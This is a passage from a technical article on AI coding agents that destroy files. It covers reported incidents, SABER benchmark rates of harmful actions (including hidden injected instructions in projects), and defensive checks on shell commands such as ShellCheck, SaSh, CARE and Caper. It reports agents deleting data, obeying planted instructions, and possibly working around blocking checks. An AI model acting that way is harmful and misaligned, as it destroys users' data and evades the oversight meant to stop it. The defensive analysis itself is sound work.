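Some reports may also blame the wrong program. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user says a friend's documents vanished from a Mac on September 22, the day the friend first used the Codex app. Full access was off, and the session log contained no command that deleted or moved the documents. The Mac's trash had changed five seconds before the first session began. The user suspects the app itself rather than a command the agent ran.

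The reports show that such losses can happen and what causes them. Such reports have continued with newer models. In a GitHub report titled *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd*, the user lasertiger says an incident with GPT-6 Sol on Linux cost over $10,000.

### Measured rates of harmful actions

In OpenAI's pre-release comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly less reliable than GPT-5.5 at leaving protected data alone, but serious failures were uncommon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. The Decoder reports that instructions to be especially persistent made destructive actions more likely.

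*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides actual rates. It gave 13 models 716 tasks in realistic software projects, each in its own container, and examined both the commands and the state of the project afterwards. In 289 tasks, an attacker had hidden malicious instructions in the project. Another 186 had no attacker and a reasonable request, but the model could carry it out in a safe or a risky way, such as resetting a whole database where a small change would do. In the remaining 241, a comment or settings file indicated that the requested action would be unsafe there.

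The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one harmful action, excluding runs in which the model did no harm but also nothing useful.

| | Hidden instructions | Risky shortcut, no attacker | Warning in the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models | 70.1 | 68.3 | 82.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.7 | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.0 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3 | 75.9 | 91.9 |

The middle column is closest to the cases above, and its rates are almost as high as those with an attacker. Across the whole test, misunderstanding the task was the most common cause of harm, accounting for 47.7% of harmful runs, while following hidden instructions accounted for 25.4%.

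Leaving out the useless runs raises the percentages. For Opus 4.6, which had the lowest overall rate, all 716 runs divide up like this:

```
harmful                        46.8%
completed safely               31.0%
refused for a good reason       7.7%
no harm, but no use either     14.5%

46.8 / (100 − 14.5) = 54.7%
```

The published rate of 54.7% corresponds to just under half of all runs. The exclusion is reasonable because a model that failed every task could otherwise appear safe.

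In this test, a single violation of any size is enough to count as "harmful". Violations include deleting files, leaking data, setting overly loose permissions and recommending an unsafe action. Fixed rules detect most violations, and a language model then checks for others. The model can add violations but can't remove any that the rules have flagged, so false alarms from either source raise the harm rate.

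The choice of agent software made little difference. On a sample of 100 tasks, the average rate ranged from 67.8% to 70.5% across three programs. The models tested are older than those in the summer's incidents, and newer ones may do better.

Hu and colleagues built every task around a danger, so even the middle column does not measure how often agents do damage in ordinary work. Suppose one ordinary task in 200 offered a tempting but harmful shortcut, and a model took it 60% of the time. The model would then do harm in 0.3% of its tasks. SABER provides an estimate of the 60%, but the one in 200 is invented, and finding the real figure would require a sample of everyday requests.

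## Checking a command before it runs

Some of the losses described above would have been avoidable if someone had looked at a list of the files before the command deleted them. Making such a list takes seconds. Other checks need extra software, a copy of the files or a second model. One faulty command can go through all of them, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

```
find /srv/logs -type f -name *.log -mtime 30 -delete
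```

A model asked to delete the log files older than 30 days in `/srv/logs` might write a command with two faults from the earlier table of ten commands, an unquoted pattern and `30` in place of `+30`. Run from the same home folder as before, which contains `install.log`, the command deletes nothing and returns zero. If the pattern is quoted but the plus sign is still missing, it deletes `edge.log` and keeps `old.log`, the file it should have deleted. `bash -n` accepts both versions.

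### Reading the command and listing its targets

A reader needs to check whether the utility suits the job, what each flag does, where the command acts, and what Bash changes before the utility starts. The manual page on the same machine covers the utility and its flags. A reader who looks up `-mtime` on the page for `find` can notice that `-mtime 30` is missing a plus sign, which someone skimming the command would probably overlook because the request also contains the number 30.

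ExplainShell, a free tool, matches each part of a command with the manual passage that describes it. This saves time, but Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* that it doesn't check whether the command is correct.

The manual also can't show what Bash will do to the line. Putting `printf` in front does, and unlike `echo` it marks where each argument begins and ends:

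```
printf '[%s] ' find /srv/logs -type f -name *.log -mtime 30 -delete

[find] [/srv/logs] [-type] [f] [-name] [install.log] [-mtime] [30] [-delete]
```

The stray `install.log` reveals the missing quotes. As with `echo`, this is safe only for a single command without command substitution or redirection.

The most useful check for a deletion is to list its targets first. With `find`, this means writing `-print` in place of `-delete`:

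```
find /srv/logs -type f -name *.log -mtime 30 -print        # prints nothing
find /srv/logs -type f -name '*.log' -mtime 30 -print      # prints /srv/logs/edge.log
find /srv/logs -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -print     # prints /srv/logs/old.log
```

The empty list shows that something is wrong, and the second list shows that adding quotes was not enough. With `-ls` instead of `-print`, `find` also prints the dates. The replacement has to go exactly where `-delete` was, so that if `-delete` was misplaced, the test lists everything in the folder. If the command uses `-prune` to skip a subfolder, the test also needs `-depth`, because `-delete` turns on `-depth`, which stops `-prune` from working. For `rm` with a wildcard, `ls -d -- *.log` lists the matching names.

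Listing the files a command would affect reveals a wrong folder, pattern or file age, or tests in the wrong order, provided the reader knows roughly which files should appear. It doesn't show what a second command after a semicolon would do, or include files that appear between the listing and the deletion. It is worth doing before any command that deletes, overwrites or changes permissions on more than a few files.

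### How well people spot faulty commands

No published test seems to have measured how many faulty shell commands people catch when they read them. The nearest figure comes from Anthropic. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites its report that users approve 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. That rate alone doesn't show how carefully users check commands. Most commands an agent proposes are probably fine, so a careful user could approve 93% and reject only the bad ones. But a user who rejected 7% at random would have the same approval rate and let nearly every bad command through. Frequent prompts make careless approval more likely, because people tire of them.

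A generated explanation might help a user check a command, but the evidence covers only the quality of explanations, not their effect on readers. In *Bash-Commenter*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B to explain Bash and had people score its explanations for correctness from 1 to 4. For single-line commands, 79.5% of the explanations scored 3 or 4, and 54.5% scored 4. Longer scripts were harder to explain. For these, 69% of the explanations from GPT-4.1, a general model from 2025, scored 3 or 4, and 28% scored 4. Newer models probably do better.

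The kind of mistake matters more here than the average. Yu and colleagues examined 50 single-line commands that their model had explained badly. The most common fault, at 38%, was leaving out what a flag or option did. In one of their examples, GPT-4.1 didn't mention the flags `-print0` and `-0`, which protect filenames with spaces. An explanation such as "deletes old log files from `/srv/logs`" would sound right for the command above but wouldn't reveal either of its faults.

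A request for an explanation should therefore ask what each flag does and which files the command would affect. It may also help to make the request in a new session that doesn't include the original task, because a model given the task can repeat what the command is supposed to do instead of explaining what it does.

### ShellCheck

ShellCheck parses shell code and checks it against a large set of rules for known mistakes. Each rule has a number and a page that explains it. For the log command, ShellCheck reports the unquoted pattern (SC2061) but not the missing plus sign.

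Few of its rules about particular commands concern what those commands do. *Caruca* counts 47 such rules, of which 22 concern programming practice, such as avoiding the outdated `egrep`, ten concern quoting, and nine concern commands built into Bash. Only the other six deal with wrong arguments or harmful effects such as deleting a system folder.

A well-known bug shows how such a rule works and where it stops. In 2015 an updater for Steam, a games platform, deleted the files of several Linux users. These two lines caused it:

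```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

`$0` holds the path the script was started with, and `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it. For `/opt/steam/update.sh`, this leaves `/opt/steam`. If someone starts the script as plain `update.sh`, the path has no slash, so nothing is removed and `cd` fails because `update.sh` is a file. `STEAMROOT` is then empty, and the script runs `rm` on everything at the top of the file system.

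ShellCheck had no rule for this at the time but gained one later. It now suggests `"${STEAMROOT:?}"`, which makes Bash stop with an error if the variable is empty. This is good advice for any deletion with a variable in its path. But the rule only recognizes the shape of the `rm` command. Lazarek and colleagues give two attempted repairs that differ by one character:

```
if [ "$(realpath "$STEAMROOT/")" != "/" ]; then rm -fr "$STEAMROOT"/*; fi    # safe
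if [ "$(realpath "$STEAMROOT/")" = "/" ]; then rm -fr "$STEAMROOT"/*; fi     # disastrous
```

The top line deletes only if the folder is not the root directory, and the bottom line deletes only if it is. ShellCheck can't distinguish the two. Moving the slash from the `rm` command to the end of the assignment removes the warning but leaves the script just as dangerous.

ShellCheck is also weak on commands that pass through a second shell. In QuoteBench, according to Li and colleagues, it flagged 34.6% of the commands that worked directly and failed only in the second shell, and 11.4% of those that survived. Applied to the 292 failures and 123 survivors, this gives roughly the following counts:

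| | Broke in the second shell | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| ShellCheck warned | 101 | 14 |
| ShellCheck found nothing | 191 | 109 |

A warning was a fairly good sign that a command would break, perhaps because commands full of quotes and dollar signs trigger more rules. But 64% of the commands without a warning also broke, so a clean result was little evidence that a command would work.

Running ShellCheck takes almost no effort, so it is worth using on any script and on any single line with variables or wildcards. But following its warnings without thought can break a command, as it would have with the earlier `grep $opts` example.

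### Simulating a script's effects on files

*Caruca* describes Shseer, a program that looks for bugs such as the accidental deletion of a system folder. Shseer works out what a script would do to the shell and the file system, rather than matching patterns. SaSh, a system from the group behind Caruca, uses the same principle, which Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues explain in detail in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*.

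The method is called symbolic execution. SaSh goes through the script without running it and uses symbols for values it can't know, such as the path in `$0`. Where the script can take two courses, SaSh follows both. In the Steam updater, the `&&` after `cd` creates such a fork:

```
cd succeeds:   STEAMROOT = the folder entered    rm deletes the contents of that folder
cd fails:      STEAMROOT = empty                 rm deletes /*
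```

SaSh models `rm` as deleting every path it receives. It compares these paths with a list of critical ones and uses a solver, a program that tests whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, to check whether the script could delete a critical path. For the Steam script, SaSh reports that an empty `STEAMROOT` may lead to the deletion of `/*`. The analysis takes 4.8 seconds, although the full script has 450 lines and 83 branching points before the deletion.

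Checking every path through a long script would take too long, so SaSh simplifies. It assumes that a command succeeds unless the script handles failure, for instance with `&&` or `if`. It normally goes through a loop only three times. When it doesn't know a variable's full value, it keeps only the known beginning and end and the number of words the value might split into. It explores the branch with more destructive commands first.

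Lazarek and colleagues tested SaSh on 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs. It found 115 within a minute, while ShellCheck gave a relevant warning for 42. Once the bugs were fixed, SaSh no longer warned about any of them, but ShellCheck still warned about seven of its 42. The researchers drew partly on these scripts to decide which types of bug SaSh looks for, so it may do less well on others. Still, it found 70 new bugs in 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes, and the projects had accepted 27 of the fixes when the paper was written.

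The bug SaSh missed depended on what the user wanted. An installation script for Debian Linux printed a list of packages and then deleted the folder that the user had named. SaSh can't treat every such deletion as a mistake, because it is often the purpose of the script. For the same reason, SaSh would not catch the missing plus in the log command. It records whether a path is a file, a folder or deleted, and whether anything has read it, but not how old the file is.

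SaSh also depends on its descriptions of commands, which people wrote by hand. If it has no description of a command, it assumes that the command changes nothing. Caruca produces such descriptions automatically, in four steps:

1. A language model reads the manual page and lists the flags and the type of each argument.
2. Caruca generates many versions of the command with up to four flags. It pairs them with different situations, for instance that the path is a file, an empty folder, a full folder or missing.
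3. It runs each version in a sandbox and records the requests to the operating system and the changes to files.
4. Fixed rules turn these records into a description.

For `rm` this produces 8,749,056 combinations. Caruca infers from the runs that `rm path` deletes a file but fails on a folder, and that `rm -rf path` always leaves nothing at the path and returns zero, even if nothing was there before. The language model is used only in the first step, so misreading the manual can cause missing tests but not made-up effects.

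*Caruca* reports correct descriptions for 59 of 60 commands. The exception was `git`, which needs a repository that the tests didn't provide. With Caruca's descriptions, Shseer found the bugs in all 12 of its test scripts. The limit of four flags rarely matters, because 99.998% of some 665,000 commands in scripts on GitHub use four or fewer. But Caruca doesn't vary environment variables or the ages of files, and it tries only −1, 0 and 1 for flags that take a whole number. Its description of `find` would therefore probably miss the difference between `30` and `+30`.

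This kind of analysis is worthwhile for a script that will run many times or on other people's machines. For a single `find` command, listing the files it would affect is quicker and finds more errors.

### Trial runs

Some utilities have a dry-run flag that prints what a command would do without doing it, such as `rsync -n`, `git clean -n` and `make -n`. However, `-n` doesn't always mean a dry run. For example, `cp -n` copies files. Even `make -n` isn't entirely safe, because it still runs makefile lines marked with a plus sign. `rm` has no dry run. For `find`, replacing an action such as `-delete` with `-print` lists the files that the command would affect.

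A container allows a full trial of any command on a copy of the files. Suppose the log command is in `candidate.sh`:

```
cp -a /srv/logs /tmp/trial
docker run --rm --network none -v /tmp/trial:/srv/logs \
  -v "$PWD/candidate.sh:/candidate.sh:ro" debian bash /candidate.sh
diff -rq /srv/logs /tmp/trial      # prints: Only in /srv/logs: edge.log
```

Inside the container, the copy appears as `/srv/logs`, and the network is off. The comparison afterwards shows that the command deleted the wrong file, which reveals the missing plus sign. But the trial doesn't reveal the other fault, because the container starts in a folder without log files, so Bash leaves `*.log` unchanged and the pattern works. On the real machine, the same command would delete nothing. A trial's reliability depends on how closely it matches the environment where the command will run, including the current folder, the variables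 and the versions of the utilities.

The free Linux tool `try` avoids most of these differences by running a command on the real file system but holding back its changes. The user types `try bash candidate.sh`, reviews the list of changes, and then accepts or discards them. `try` relies on OverlayFS, a Linux feature that *Caruca* also uses for its sandbox, to put a writable layer over the original folders, which remain read-only. The command runs as if on ordinary files, but everything it writes or deletes is recorded in the upper layer. Only that layer then has to be compared with the original, which is quick even on a large disk. If started from the home folder, `try` would show no changes for the log command, but would show the deletion of `edge.log` once the quotes were in place.

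With a snapshot, the command runs for real, and the user restores the earlier state if the result is wrong. File systems such as Btrfs and ZFS can take a snapshot almost instantly. Restoring it also discards anything other programs have written since, so the user has to notice the mistake early.

None of these methods can undo a command's effects outside the machine, such as sending an email, uploading a password or deleting a row in a remote database. `try` lets network requests through, so it is unsuitable for commands from an untrusted source. Turning off the network prevents such effects but can also change what the command does. In a line such as `curl -fO "$url" && rm -rf old`, the download fails without a network, so the trial never reaches the deletion.

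A trial also shows only what a command does on that one run. The log command deletes `edge.log` today, but tomorrow that file will be 31 days old and `-mtime 30` will no longer match it. Trial runs are most useful for installers, build scripts and other programs whose effects don't appear in the command itself.

### Rules with a model for unclear cases

An agent may run hundreds of commands a day, too many for a person to test one by one. CARE (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a program that checks each command just before it runs. It is designed to decide most cases by fixed rules and to consult a language model only when the rules are inconclusive.

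CARE first simplifies the command, for example by unwrapping `bash -c`, and parses it. It then gives four scores between 0 and 1. They cover the risk of the utility and its flags, the sensitivity of the paths, any match with 139 known dangerous patterns, and suspicious structure:

```
score = 0.3 × utility + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

below 0.15:      allow
0.15 to 0.35:    unclear
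0.35 or more:    block
```

In one example, a command sets up a background script to start when the shell exits. Only the utility score is above zero, at 0.60, so the total is 0.18, which CARE treats as unclear. CARE blocks an unclear command immediately if there is strong evidence against it, such as writing to a protected path. Otherwise, it uses a language model to decide, and in this example the model blocked the command.

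Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. It blocked 75.9% of the dangerous commands and three (0.9%) of the safe ones. It needed the language model for only 23 of the 549 commands and took 2.3 milliseconds on average. Granite Guardian, a general safety model from IBM, blocked 82.3% of the dangerous commands but also 45.9% of the safe ones, which would make an agent nearly useless.

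Even a low rate of false alarms adds up if dangerous commands are rare. Liu and colleagues work out an example with 10,000 commands, of which 1% are dangerous:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous commands | 76 | 24 |
| 9,900 safe commands | 90 | 9,810 |

More than half of the blocked commands would be harmless. This is tolerable if a person can quickly override the block, but an agent working alone may give up on the task or look for a way around the check.

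Adding the language model to CARE's rules reduced the number of safe commands blocked from six to three, but it also let more harmful commands run. Of 600 harmful commands written by another model, 52.5% ran successfully when the language model decided unclear cases, compared with 37.3% under the rules alone and 74.8% with no check.

CARE doesn't use the user's request, so it can detect that a command deletes files in a sensitive place but not whether the user wanted that. For the log command, `-mtime 30` and `-mtime +30` involve the same utility, action and folder, so CARE has no basis for distinguishing them. It is a lightweight safeguard against obviously dangerous commands but is poor at catching ordinary mistakes.

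### Text, predicted effects and observed effects

The text of a command can reveal very little about what it will do. `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but the project's Makefile determines what is deleted, which could include the source code and its whole history. Caper, the system that Wu and colleagues propose, therefore runs a command before deciding about it.

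Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container and runs the command inside it with the network off. It records what the command does and withholds the output from the agent. The record has a median size of 62.5 KB and is mostly routine activity, so Caper reduces it to a report of about 0.9 KB. The report lists changed files, attempted network connections, output, and any reads of passwords or keys. For small text files, it also shows what changed. A language model then compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves the command, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason, so that it can try something safer.

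To test whether observation helps, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asks for secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a twin with the same request and the same command but a harmless tool. A system that judges only the text has no way to tell the twins apart. The table shows the results in percent, with the same model as judge in the last three rows:

| What the judge receives | Tasks ending in harm | Tasks finished safely | Harmless twins blocked |
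|---|---|---|---|
| no judge | 71.6 | 17.6 | – |
| the conversation and the command | 17.6 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| the same, plus predicted effects | 3.9 | 60.8 | 61.8 |
| the same, plus observed effects | 7.8 | 60.8 | 1.0 |

The model predicted each command's effects by reading the command and the files it refers to. Using these predictions prevented harm in four more tasks out of 102 than using observed effects, a difference that could be chance. But with predictions the judge remained unsure and blocked 63 of the 102 harmless commands, compared with one when it had observed effects. The main benefit of running the command first is that harmless work can continue.

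Observing a command's effects doesn't make up for a weak judge. When a less capable model was the judge, adding observed effects cut the share of blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Giving the stronger judge more context didn't help either. When it received only the command and its observed effects, harm fell to 1.0% and it blocked none of the twins. That result may not carry over to real projects, where the same deletion can be a disaster or exactly what the user asked for. In these tasks, nobody ever wants the hidden deletion, so a judge loses nothing by ignoring the request.

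Wu and colleagues also compared Caper with existing systems, including CARE, Claude Code's automatic approval mode and YoloFS, the file system mentioned earlier that takes snapshots while an agent works. They ran the comparison on their own tasks and on 682 tasks from SABER. All figures are percentages.

| System | SABER: harm | SABER: finished safely | Hidden harm: harm | Harmless twins blocked |
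|---|---|---|---|---|
| no approval | 19.7 | 57.4 | 71.6 | – |
| CARE | 15.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Code's automatic mode | 14.8 | 44.0 | 62.7 | 3.9 |
| YoloFS | 21.2 | 54.1 | 35.3 | – |
| Caper | 6.7 | 48.6 | 7.8 | 1.0 |

The SABER figures here are much lower than those given above because the researchers used a different agent, corrected false alarms in the scoring and counted every run. CARE hardly reduced the hidden harm, as one would expect of a system that reads only the command. YoloFS shows the agent what has changed and relies on it to undo any damage. The agent did so in 66 of the 102 runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm, so it helps to have a separate judge decide before the changes become final.

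On SABER, Caper reduced harm by 13 percentage points compared with no approval, but the share of tasks finished safely also fell by almost nine points. More runs ended with the agent declining or asking the user. Each decision took about three seconds, plus half a second for the sandbox if the command went ahead. This delay is short for an agent but long for someone typing commands by hand.

Caper would probably approve the log command once the quotes were in place. The report would list one deleted log file in the folder the user named, which looks like what the user asked for. It would not give the file's age. It would also omit `old.log`, which the command should have deleted but didn't, because the report lists only changes. The judge could still detect the missing plus by reading the command, but the observed effects would not help.

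### Which check finds which error

The table assumes that `bash -n` comes first and that a person who knows the purpose of the command reads the list of targets.

| Kind of error | Example | Checks that can find it | Checks that usually miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| syntax error | missing quote | `bash -n`, ShellCheck | none of the automatic ones |
| invented flag | `-older 30` | manual page, trial run | `bash -n`, ShellCheck |
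| wrong sign or value | `-mtime 30` | manual page, list of targets, trial run on a copy | ShellCheck, SaSh, CARE, probably Caper |
| unquoted pattern | `-name *.log` | `printf`, ShellCheck | trial run in a different folder |
| empty variable in a path | `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` | `printf`, SaSh, ShellCheck for familiar patterns | `bash -n` |
| text altered by a second shell | `ssh web1 "..."` | trial run through the same shells | reading, ShellCheck |
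| unrequested second command | `...; rm -rf cache` | reading, trial run, Caper | list of the first command's targets |
| harm inside another program | `make clean` | trial run, Caper | reading the command alone, ShellCheck, CARE |
| effect on another machine | upload, remote deletion | reading, trial run with the network off | snapshots and `try`, which can't undo it |
| request with two readings | "older than 30 days" | list of targets, a question to the user | every automatic check |
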